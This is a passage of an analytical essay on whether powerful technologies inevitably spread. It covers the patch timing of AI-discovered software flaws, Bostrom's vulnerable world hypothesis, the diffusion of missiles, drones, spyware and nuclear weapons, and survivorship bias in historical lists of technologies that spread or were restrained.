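The times are medians, so meeting these dates would have protected only half of the machines in each row. The dates are also rough, because organisations may have sped up since February and a fix for an unusual flaw may take longer than two weeks. An office computer could still be safe if the maintainer heard of the flaw in July. For the typical organisation in the Moody's data, the maintainer had to hear within about three weeks of the announcement, but Anthropic had passed on fewer than a tenth of its findings by September. For network equipment that is slow to be patched, the maintainer would have had to hear eight months before the announcement.

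Surveys of security staff suggest faster patching. In a Cloud Security Alliance study of 900 organisations, described in SC Media's *Most organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report breaches*, 9 per cent claimed to fix serious flaws within a day and another 74 per cent within a week. These figures are self-reported, and the study's sponsor sells security software. When the security company Detectify tested its customers' systems, it found that technology companies had resolved 37.4 per cent of serious flaws within 90 days and public bodies only 8.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026). Detectify's chief executive attributed the public bodies' record to old equipment, slow purchasing and services that are hard to switch off, problems that more warning would not remove.

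Preparation can get faster, though. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that customers of another security company, Synack, took an average of 63 days to repair a flaw in 2024 and 38 days in 2025. These customers pay for continual testing, so they are probably quicker than most.

### Exposure and actual harm

The technology therefore spread before safeguards were ready for much of the software Anthropic had scanned, and for many organisations that were slow to install fixes. Mozilla, which had both the model and engineers to act on its findings, had repaired hundreds of flaws before GLM-5.3 came out.

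An exposed system may never be attacked. Microsoft counts about 2,000 flaws that attackers have used, out of nearly 383,000 disclosed since 1999, so most unrepaired flaws will probably never be exploited. But when attackers do exploit a flaw, they can do so quickly. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began using between July and September, and the attacks began an average of three days after public disclosure. Yet Rapid7's Christiaan Beek, in Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026), said that the sharp rise in flaws discovered with AI had not led to a matching rise in attacks. Only 8 per cent of the threat reports his company followed mentioned AI as part of an operation. His figures cover only about the first month after GLM-5.3's release.

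Lambert went further in early autumn, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have caused more incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. He still largely held this view after the wave of serious disclosures in October, though he admitted to being nervous about it. If he is right, the months of restricted access improved safety less than Anthropic supposed. His claim can't be tested, however, and a leak in April would have given attackers the model while the 271 flaws in Firefox were still open.

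By December the most capable AI models had improved again. Two new OpenAI models broke into a British test network that had no deliberately planted route for an attacker, so they had to devise their own techniques. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said this did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. According to Help Net Security, he still urged British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

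AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If its July estimate of four to seven months for hacking still holds, an open model with the new skill would appear between April and July 2027, counting from the December announcement, or sooner, counting from the models' release. By then, some network equipment may still lack fixes for flaws that Mythos Preview found in the spring of 2026.

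## Spread to states and spread to individuals

A technology can spread to every government without spreading to individuals. Governments are few and easy to find. They have territory, armies and trade to lose, so other governments can threaten them, and they can sign treaties and admit inspectors. A government also needs many people to carry out an attack, and some may refuse, whereas an individual may need no help. An individual may also not care about surviving, and the police seldom know which of millions of people to watch.

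### Ten states and ten million people

Suppose that ten states have a weapon and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 1 per cent. Now suppose that ten million people have the weapon and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it in a given year. Each person is a thousand times less likely to misuse it than each state, but on average ten people will misuse it every year, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000.

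If *n* holders each have a chance *p* of misusing the weapon, the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*, so ten thousand people of this kind carry the same yearly risk as the ten states. For the risk from ten million people to fall to 1 per cent, each person's chance of misuse would have to be only one in a billion.

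The figures are invented, and people who seek out a weapon are probably more dangerous than the average person. Limiting a technology to a few holders also does not make it safe. If the ten states keep the weapon for 50 years at the same yearly risk, the chance that at least one misuses it rises to 39 per cent. The calculation also leaves out how much harm each misuse does. Billions of people own kitchen knives, and somebody attacks another person with one every day, but no country collapses as a result. A single misuse by a state with thousands of nuclear warheads could kill hundreds of millions of people.

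Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the number of holders also affects which motives are dangerous. If only one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, a handful of holders would cause little alarm. The danger would come instead from motives that ordinary leaders share, such as the fear that an enemy will strike first. When millions of people hold a weapon, the danger comes from motives that hardly anyone has, such as those of the "apocalyptic residual", Bostrom's term for the few who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

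### When holders influence one another

The sum assumes that one holder's misuse doesn't change the likelihood of another's. This is clearly not true of states with nuclear weapons, since an attack by one could provoke an attack by another. Individuals also copy one another. Bostrom expects that after one attack with a new weapon, people everywhere would see such an attack as something a person could do.

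Groups also pass skills to one another. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, criticises earlier studies of terrorism for treating each group as a separate case. Before al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, it sent commanders and operatives to learn from Hezbollah, a Lebanese group with which it had deep theological disagreements. According to ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, al-Shabaab and the Somali branch of Islamic State are now working with Yemen's Houthi rebels to develop drones.

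Copying tends to produce clusters of attacks, and holders may also share an obstacle that stops them all. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a method of attack works at all, and that if it works, one holder in 100,000 will use it successfully in a given year. Each holder's average chance of success is then one in a million, so the expected number of attacks among ten million holders is ten. But the chance of any attack that year is only about 10 per cent, because if the method doesn't work nobody succeeds, and if it does about a hundred people succeed. When we are unsure whether an attack is possible, multiplying the average chance by the number of holders therefore makes misuse look more certain than it is. A fix that closes the same hole on every computer similarly stops all would-be attackers at once.

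### Horowitz on money and organisation

How widely a military technology spreads depends partly on what adopting it requires. Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to the theory, a state or group that adopts a new way of fighting needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. An innovation that requires little money or organisational change should spread widely, while one that requires a lot of both should stay with a few rich and adaptable states.

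Aircraft carriers are powerful, but most states have responded to them without acquiring any. According to the *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz found that most countries prefer to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, which cost less than a carrier fleet. Other countries ally themselves with the leading naval power.

Nuclear weapons need a great deal of money but, in his view, less reorganisation. Many states that could afford them rely on an alliance with the United States instead. He expects the cost to fall as information spreads and more scientists gain experience, which would allow new states to build them, and he notes that a state can invest in a nuclear programme gradually. This could be read as an argument about price, but it also leaves room for choice, because a state that could build the bomb may still decide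 that relying on an ally is cheaper.

Suicide bombing is the reverse. Almost any group can afford it, but adopting it requires a group to change how it recruits and trains. Horowitz found that the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA, both experienced and well known, never adopted it. The Palestine Liberation Organization adopted it only after about twenty years. Al-Qaeda, which was young and had no established way of working, adopted it readily.

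Horowitz used a group's age to measure how hard it finds change. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics replied that this does not fit the management research his theory draws on, and that a group's size would be a better measure. The two sides disagree about which groups resist change, but both accept that a low price is not enough for a technology to spread.

The theory describes the demand for a technology better than its supply. A group may have the money and organisation to use a technology that nobody will sell to them.

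### Missiles, drones and spyware

The United States and the Soviet Union introduced shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles in the late 1960s, designed for ordinary soldiers and light enough for one person to carry. By September 1973 Italian police had arrested Palestinian militants near Rome's airport with Soviet-made missiles, and in 1978 guerrillas shot down an airliner in Rhodesia with one. From 1986 the United States gave Stinger missiles to Afghan fighters resisting the Soviet occupation, and it later spent millions of dollars trying to buy back the unfired ones. In 2002 attackers fired two missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, and missed.

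Small groups got these missiles within about five years, but more than half a century later they still depend on what governments make, give away or fail to guard. Governments can therefore limit the supply, and many have agreed on stricter export rules and destroyed surplus stocks. Attacks on airliners remain rare but have not stopped.

"Armed drone" covers two technologies that have spread in different ways. The first is a large military aircraft of the kind the United States began using for strikes in 2001. States sell these to one another. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) reports that Turkey had supplied at least ten African countries since the beginning of 2022, and that India, Belgium, Croatia, Kuwait and Angola were among the countries waiting for deliveries. Some armed groups also have military drones, usually because a state helped them. BISI's *The Weaponisation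 of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* recounts that the Houthis, whom Iran supports, claimed an attack on Abu Dhabi on 17 January 2022 that combined drones with ballistic missiles. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) reports that the army in Sudan's civil war gets its drones from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, while its paramilitary opponent gets them through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming it.

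The other kind is a civilian drone converted into a weapon. Islamic State was using such drones in Iraq by 2016. *What's driving conflict today* (2025), by the conflict monitor ACLED, counts 469 non-state armed groups worldwide that had used drones in attacks in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. They include insurgents, militias, gangs and drug cartels. By contrast, *Drones*, an article by the South African research institute ISS, reports that only about nine armed groups in Africa had acquired military-grade drones.

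Counts of drone users vary. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, gives an earlier total of just over 65 groups known to possess drones. The difference probably reflects both growth and what each organisation treats as a separate group. The growth is clear. The Guardian reports that in Colombia, one count of drone attacks rose from 38 in 2024 to 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry's count rose from 61 to 333. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises an American study that found 221 attacks with weaponised drones by cartels or other criminal groups in Mexico between 2021 and 2025. Twenty-seven were fatal, killing 77 people.

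Horowitz's theory fits these civilian drones well, because they are cheap and a small team can use them without reorganising a whole force. Supply is not an obstacle either. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread in Myanmar to commercial parts, freely available knowledge, improvised workshops and networks through which groups share what they learn. A government that wants to stop the spread has to deal with a large civilian market as well as a few arms factories.

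Commercial spyware is software that a company sells for breaking into phones and computers. Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO, is the best-known example. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that 80 countries had bought such tools or hacking services over ten years, according to the British engineering magazine IET. By April 2026 the figure was about 100, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). *Ψηφιακός πόλεμος χωρίς σύνορα* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, adds that the targets increasingly include bankers and wealthy executives as well as journalists and dissidents. The NCSC counts purchases, so its figures do not show how many countries could build such a tool or still have one that works.

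Spyware can also spread beyond the customers who buy it. During 2025 Google tracked Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, as it passed between three users. A spyware company's customer first used it against selected targets. A suspected Russian espionage group then used it against Ukrainians, and finally a criminal group operating from China used it on a large scale to make money. The security company iVerify, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), called this the first known mass attack on iPhones. Google does not know how the kit changed hands but suspects a market in second-hand tools. Coruna took at most about a year to get from a paying customer to criminals, though such a kit loses much of its value once Apple fixes the flaws and users update their phones.

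| Technology | First state use | Reached small groups | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | United States, 1945 | No known case | None |
| Shoulder-fired missiles | United States and Soviet Union, late 1960s | Palestinian militants, by 1973 | Governments' stocks |
| Military attack drones | United States, 2001 | Houthis, by 2022 | Help from a state |
| Converted civilian drones | Both states and groups use them | Islamic State, by 2016 | Shops and workshops |
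| Phone spyware | Governments, early 2010s | Criminal group, 2025 | Unknown, perhaps resale |

### What Aum Shinrikyo achieved

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make weapons that mostly states had made before. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and hundreds of millions of dollars in assets. It built its own laboratories and a chemical plant, and it could draw on the published scientific literature. The police were also slow to investigate it because it was a religious organisation.

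The group's biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone, but its chemists produced a nerve agent, which members released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. The two attacks killed about twenty people and injured thousands. Police raided the group's buildings two days after the second attack, and courts later sentenced its leader and twelve followers to death.

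A rich and skilled private group could therefore turn public knowledge into a deadly weapon in a few years. But Aum did far less damage than states had done with similar weapons. Iraq's government killed thousands in a single chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. Aum's limited success with chemicals adds some support to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that information and money are not enough, though one case is too little evidence to judge how often other groups would fail.

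The Aum case is better evidence about motive. Bostrom cites Aum and al-Qaeda as groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. That he cites two among the many groups that have used terrorism suggests this wish is rare, but his argument requires only one such group. Aum would have been much more dangerous if it could have bought a working weapon or got reliable help with the steps where it failed.

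### Bostrom's easy nukes

Building a nuclear weapon requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Bostrom removes this obstacle in a thought experiment. He asks what would have happened if Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

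Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, students and professors would have wondered what it was hiding, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have discovered it independently. Governments might then have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions, and his pessimistic version ends with societies fighting civil wars with nuclear weapons.

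If one adult in ten million wanted to destroy a city, a world of several billion adults would contain hundreds of such people. Bostrom makes the same kind of estimate, reasoning that among so many people a small fraction will choose almost any action, however destructive. The spread of city-destroying technology to everyone would therefore be catastrophic even if almost everyone were peaceful.

The conclusion depends on how easy the weapon is to make and how much damage it does. Bostrom also imagines "moderately easy nukes", which take five semi-skilled people a year to build and produce a small explosion. He thinks most cities might survive, although well-funded terrorist groups would be a much greater threat. If the same five people could produce a disease that killed billions from one release, he expects some group would destroy civilisation within a few years.

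Bostrom stipulates that the weapon in his thought experiment is easy to make, so the thought experiment can't show that any real technology will be. He considers it an open question whether such a technology is waiting to be found, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that none is. According to the summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns of the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance to prevent it. The history of weapons gives his doubt some support, since small groups have acquired missiles and drones but none is known to have had a nuclear weapon.

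One of Bostrom's proposals would reduce the number of people who hold a technology without denying others its benefits. Governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting any laboratory buy a machine for making it. Thousands of scientists would still get DNA, but the authorities would have only those companies to inspect. This would work only while the machines were hard to build privately. Toner argues that equivalent controls on AI would become more invasive and less effective as the number of people to watch grew.

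### Companies and criminal gangs

Companies, militias and gangs fall between governments and individuals, and they often determine how far a technology spreads. Governments can restrain companies, which have addresses, bank accounts and managers whom a court can punish. In November 2021, for example, the US government restricted American firms' dealings with the spyware company NSO. But companies also have a commercial reason to find more customers, which can spread a technology from one holder to many.

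Companies, rather than governments, were the first to develop advanced AI. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI Power Paradox*, wrote that outside China a handful of specialist firms controlled what AI models could do and who could use them. A government that wants to limit the number of holders can start with those firms, but the number can rise quickly if a firm publishes a model's weights or the weights leak. Bremmer and Suleyman note that Meta's Llama-1, intended only for approved researchers, appeared online within days of its release in 2023.

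Criminal gangs are more numerous than large AI companies and harder to find, but most want money rather than destruction, so better security and a higher risk of arrest can discourage them. This works less well when they live in countries that will not hand them over. The British research institute Chatham House (2024) describes a growing division of labour among cybercriminals that has greatly increased the threat of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Gangs can buy the skills they lack, which reduces both the money and the reorganisation that a new adopter needs in Horowitz's theory.

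Even so, SOFX reports that nationally significant cyber incidents in Britain doubled in a year and that state-backed attackers caused most of them. Ta Nea quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as including attacks that come indirectly from states, so criminals whom a government tolerates or hires may have carried out some of them. The figures suggest that a few attackers with large budgets can be more dangerous than many with small ones, at least while the most advanced tools remain expensive.

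### Chief executives, street vendors and terrorists

Suleyman forecasts that the good and bad effects of powerful AI will reach every level of society as it spreads, "in the hands of CEOs, street vendors, and terrorists alike". His historical examples partly support this. Engines reached all three groups, but a street vendor may have a motor scooter, while only a few air forces have advanced fighter engines. Books likewise reached far more people than printing presses did. Nuclear weapons are the clearest counterexample, since no terrorist is known to have had one.

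The combustion engine may still be the best comparison for AI. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argues that AI resembles the engine or electricity more than it resembles a particular weapon. Everyone can have a technology of that kind while only a few states have the money and organisation for its most powerful military uses. If AI follows the same course, terrorists will have some AI, but whether it is good enough to cause a disaster depends on whether they can get a specific level of capability, which can't be inferred from how widely AI in general has spread.

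Better evidence for the forecast comes from AI. In their 2023 essay, Bremmer and Suleyman expected open versions of leading models to appear two or three years after the originals, but open versions have since been appearing within months. This makes a terrorist more likely to be able to get a given level of skill. But the same essay says that most countries have neither the money nor the know-how to compete for leadership in AI, and it leaves open whether a few firms will keep their advantage or many smaller ones will overtake them. A chief executive and a street vendor may therefore both use AI without the vendor having access to the most capable systems.

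## Whether the historical sample is biased

To support the claim that powerful technologies spread, Suleyman, Barnett and others cite examples of technologies that did. How much these examples prove depends on how people chose them. If people list only technologies that have spread, the list won't show how many others failed to.

### A list that failures cannot join

Suleyman and Bhaskar count 24 general-purpose technologies before the present wave. *Economic Transformations*, the 2005 book in which the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar drew up the best-known list of them, gives the same number. According to Wikipedia's *General-purpose technology*, one of the book's tests for including a technology is that it comes to be widely used across the economy.

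Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition also requires wide use, so a technology that stayed in one or two industries cannot be on such a list, however powerful it was. The selection criteria therefore guarantee that all 24 technologies spread.

According to Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, hydrogen fuel cells have many of the features that could make a technology general-purpose, but engineers have not made them efficient enough for wide use. If engineers succeed, fuel cells will join the list of general-purpose technologies and look like another confirmation that such technologies spread, but if they fail, the list will stay as it is. Bekar and colleagues also say the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, so nobody in 1950 could have used the list to predict that computers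 would spread.

None of this makes the list less suited to its own purpose, which is to help economists study how such technologies affect growth. Unlike some economists, Bekar and colleagues don't define a general-purpose technology partly by its large, lasting effect on the whole economy, because nobody could then ask whether these technologies always have such an effect. They think lasers are one that doesn't, because lasers are used everywhere from shops to hospitals but fitted into the existing economy without disrupting it. By the same reasoning, anyone who wants to ask whether powerful technologies always spread needs a definition of "powerful" that doesn't include spread.

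The number 24 is also partly a matter of taste. In a review of *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Mokyr (2006) asks why ships and printing presses are on the list when the screw, which goes into almost any machine, is not. He adds that if the wheel qualifies, the pulley and the lever might too. Bekar and colleagues accept that these technologies differ from others only in degree, and mention scholars who recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution. A list of three or of fifty would show the same perfect record, because every entry would have to meet the same requirement.

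The only entries in the record that could still turn out to be counterexamples are predictions. Bekar and colleagues describe biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotisation as emerging general-purpose technologies and say that the potential of the first two was clear early on, but nanotechnology could still fall short of their expectations.

### How forgetting failures changes the rate

Survivorship bias is the error of judging from a sample that contains only the cases that passed some filter. The definition of a general-purpose technology is an extreme filter because it excludes every technology that failed to spread. Memory is a weaker filter. People notice the technologies around them, and firms, museums and textbooks preserve the history of those technologies. A technology that never spread has few users to remember it.

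Suppose that history contains 40 powerful technologies and that 24 of them spread, a true rate of 60 per cent. Suppose also that people remember 95 per cent of those that spread but only 20 per cent of the rest. On average, they will remember about 23 that spread and three that did not, so about 88 per cent of the technologies they remember will have spread.

If *r* is the true share of technologies that spread, *a* is the chance that people remember one that spread, and *b* is the chance that they remember one that did not, then the share of remembered technologies that spread is *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*). This share is sensitive to how often people forget technologies that did not spread, as the table shows for the same 40 technologies.

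| Chance of remembering a failure | Failures remembered, out of 16 | Share of remembered technologies that spread |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15.2 | 60% |
| 50% | 8 | 74% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 88% |
| 5% | 0.8 | 97% |
| 0% | 0 | 100% |

These numbers are invented, and they don't show that the true rate is low. If all 40 technologies had spread, people would remember 38 of them, and the remembered rate would be 100 per cent. It would also be 100 per cent if some had failed and people had forgotten every failure. A perfect record on a list of this kind is therefore almost no evidence that the true rate is either high or low.

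### Rogers and the pro-innovation bias

Researchers who study how innovations spread have acknowledged a bias of this sort. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard book on the subject, Everett Rogers describes a "pro-innovation bias" in his own field in the chapter *Contributions and Criticisms of Diffusion Research*. He writes that most studies imply that everyone should adopt an innovation, do so quickly, and neither alter nor reject it. He thinks the bias is more dangerous because researchers seldom state it openly.

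Rogers gives several reasons why diffusion research has favoured innovations that spread. One of the field's founding studies, published in 1943, followed hybrid corn among Iowa farmers. The corn was profitable for all of them, which was not true of most later innovations and their adopters. Organisations that wanted an innovation to spread often paid for the research. Researchers who chose their own topics tended to pick innovations that were spreading fast, because those seemed more interesting. Successful innovations also leave a record of who adopted them and when, while failed ones leave few traces to study. By the 1980s the field had produced more than 3,000 publications, and Rogers concluded that researchers had learned much more from them about adoption than about rejection, and more about continued use than about abandonment.

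His most important admission for the question of containment is that researchers failed to study what he calls antidiffusion programmes, which are organised attempts to stop something harmful, such as cigarettes or drugs, from spreading. The largest body of work on how things spread therefore included little about how well people can prevent it.

Rogers used the seat belt as an example of an innovation whose spread had stalled, since only 20 to 25 per cent of Americans were then using one. In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring drivers to wear seat belts, most other states followed, and about nine in ten Americans now wear them. A researcher who had classed seat belts as a failure would therefore have been right only for a time. But their use rose largely because legislators required it, so the case is poor evidence that technologies spread by themselves.

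### Maas's survey of restraint

In 2022 Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, looked for the cases that such research leaves out. He collected examples of long delay and of what he calls technological restraint, a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from using it. He presented the work as a first sketch and said that many of the cases needed more study.

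Some of the delays he describes have little to do with danger. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before John Kay introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, although earlier craftsmen had the skills to make one. In England, inventors and investors long avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned the machines. In the United States, electric cars competed on equal terms with petrol cars in the early 1900s but then lost, partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring.

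His weapons cases are more relevant here. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", radioactive material meant to be scattered over an enemy, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States also abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft, cruise missiles with nuclear engines, and several plans for space-based missile defense.

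Maas argues that historians and the public tend to overlook cases of restraint and misread the ones they notice. People tend to remember new weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget those that were proposed but never built. When they do learn of an abandoned project, they often assume that it would never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas accepts that this is sometimes true, but he finds that in other cases officials quarrelled or lost interest, and in a few they worried about risks, treaties or public opinion. He therefore thinks his list underestimates how often restraint has happened.

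Some of the cases on Maas's list are weaker than they look. He credits treaties with ending American attempts to control the weather during the Vietnam War, but the cloud-seeding stopped in 1972 and the treaty against such methods dates from 1977, though it may have discouraged anyone from starting again. He also refers to a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but the shogunate restricted the making of guns while keeping stocks of its own, and farmers went on using guns against wild animals. Project Westford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit, went ahead as a trial in 1963 before communications satellites made it pointless. These details do not refute Maas, who expected corrections, but anyone counting carefully would drop some of his entries and reclassify others.

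### Technologies that AI Impacts says people resisted

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, has gathered cases for a similar purpose. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a resisted temptation as a case in which someone could expect to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. The group has investigated three cases (geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials). Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a longer list of possible cases it has not investigated, including airships, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

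In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) summarizes the three cases that his colleague Jeffrey Heninger researched. The first is geoengineering, which here means putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the experiments needed. The second is human challenge trials, which test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. They might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first such trial for the disease came after regulators had approved several vaccines. The third is nuclear power, which Italy banned. In the United States, safety rules raised the cost of building a nuclear plant tenfold.

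The estimates are rough. Korzekwa writes that earlier vaccines would have saved many thousands of lives, while the project's own table gives a range of 100,000 to a million. His main doubt is whether any one actor would have captured the benefits. Cooling the planet would help everybody, so no single country or company would have collected trillions of dollars from it, and the incentive anyone resisted may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion.

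Nuclear power is an odd entry on a list of technologies that people resisted, since about thirty countries use it. It could equally well go on a list of technologies that spread. The right list depends on whether "spread" means that a technology reached many countries or that people used it as much as its price would have allowed. The list of technologies that spread uses the first meaning, and the list of resisted technologies uses the second.

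A larger problem is that AI Impacts looked for examples of restraint, by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier writing. Its sample is therefore biased too, in the opposite direction from the list of 24. The method suits the group's own question of what circumstances lead people to resist a profitable technology, but it cannot show how often they do. Maas collected his cases in much the same way.

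Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, goes further than either, saying that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She includes machines that nobody wants, so the claim is true but not very informative. Her list of valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons is more useful. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration did not allow human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A Chinese court imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

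She also points out that progress can be slow when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. If demand drove the development of useful technologies as strongly as some people suppose, that attempt should have come sooner. But penicillin did then spread across the world, so its history also fits the view that powerful technologies eventually spread.

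A single case of restraint can refute the claim that all powerful technologies spread, even if it comes from a biased sample. To test the weaker claim that most of them spread, we need to know how many did not.

Many of the cases also concern whether people develop a technology at all. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that rules to prevent innovation are much easier to make work than rules to prevent proliferation, because proliferation involves designs and skills that already exist. If so, a long list of weapons that nobody built is weak evidence of how well governments can confine a weapon that somebody has.

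### The nuclear count

Nuclear weapons are the best case for a count because historians can list the countries that tried and stopped as well as those that succeeded. Nuclear programmes are hard to hide because they need large plants and many people, and rival governments have strong reasons to look for them.

They can also compare the outcome with a forecast by President John F. Kennedy. At a press conference in March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, he said that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He added the condition "unless we are successful", referring to efforts such as the test ban he was then negotiating. Although people often quote the forecast as a failed prediction, Kennedy was describing what he feared would happen by default, and governments then did a great deal to prevent it.

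| Year | Kennedy's fear | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | | 4: United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France |
| 1970 | 10 | 5, with China, or 6 if we include Israel |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | At most 7, with India |
| 2026 | | 9, with Pakistan and North Korea |

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. India tested a device in 1974 but called it peaceful and did not have a usable weapon until later. South Africa is missing from the table because it built six bombs in the 1980s and dismantled them before there was a later forecast to compare with the one from 1975. It is the only country to have made its own nuclear weapons and given them up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, and sent them to Russia.

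Maas estimates that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and says that they abandoned most of them. Counting South Africa, ten states have built a bomb, so between 26 and 32 per cent of the programmes succeeded and 21 to 28 did not. He also refers to dozens of programmes that states cancelled voluntarily, which overstates the number. Sweden chose to give up its plans in the 1960s, but South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy American pressure. War and inspections ended Iraq's programme, and Israeli aircraft destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007.

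The rate also depends on what counts as a programme. "Considered" covers both governments whose officials discussed the bomb for a few months and governments that spent years on it. If half of the 31 to 38 never got beyond discussion, the ten successes came from 16 to 19 serious attempts. Even for the technology whose failures scholars have counted best, the success rate could be about a quarter or more than half, and a writer on either side can choose the definition that suits the argument.

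Under any of these definitions, nuclear weapons are a clear exception to a law that powerful technologies always spread. They are as powerful as any weapon ever made, and their existence has been public since 1945, yet no new state has acquired them since North Korea's first test in 2006. They give much less support to the idea that restraint is easy, because American alliances and a treaty with inspections hindered their spread, as did the difficulty of making fissile material and learning the skills.

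*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and these works give reasons for caution about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. One of the works argues that the later treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the weapon from others. Many of the scholars also note that nuclear weapons are one narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. Even a good count of nuclear programmes therefore covers only one unusual technology, and we cannot extend its success rate to the other 39 in the example.

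### Objections to the list of failures

People who believe that technologies spread can reply that most of the forgotten failures were not worth developing. The reply is strong for many of Maas's cases. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and expensive, and by the time the United States cancelled its programme in 1961, ballistic missiles and in-flight refuelling had removed most of the reason for them. Tests never showed that Excalibur, a proposed X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, would work as a weapon. Teller's bomb would have been far more powerful than any target required. Grace herself says that nuclear and biological weapons, and perhaps chemical ones, may be rare because they are not very useful. Barnett and colleagues likewise restrict their claim to technologies that nothing else can replace.

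In the example of 40 technologies, suppose ten of the sixteen that did not spread were poor value all along. If we remove them, 24 out of 30 spread, or 80 per cent. This correction is fair only if we apply the same test to the 24 that did spread, including those that looked like poor value at the start. The first motor cars were slow and unreliable, and a strict judge in 1890 might have excluded them.

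A technology's value can also be low because people held it back. Korzekwa points out that most technologies get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, as wind and solar power did. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper too until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced construction, engineers had less chance to try out small designs, and costs rose. A historian who attributes the slow spread of nuclear power to its high cost may therefore be mistaking a result of restraint for the original cause. But we can't assume that every abandoned technology would have improved with practice.

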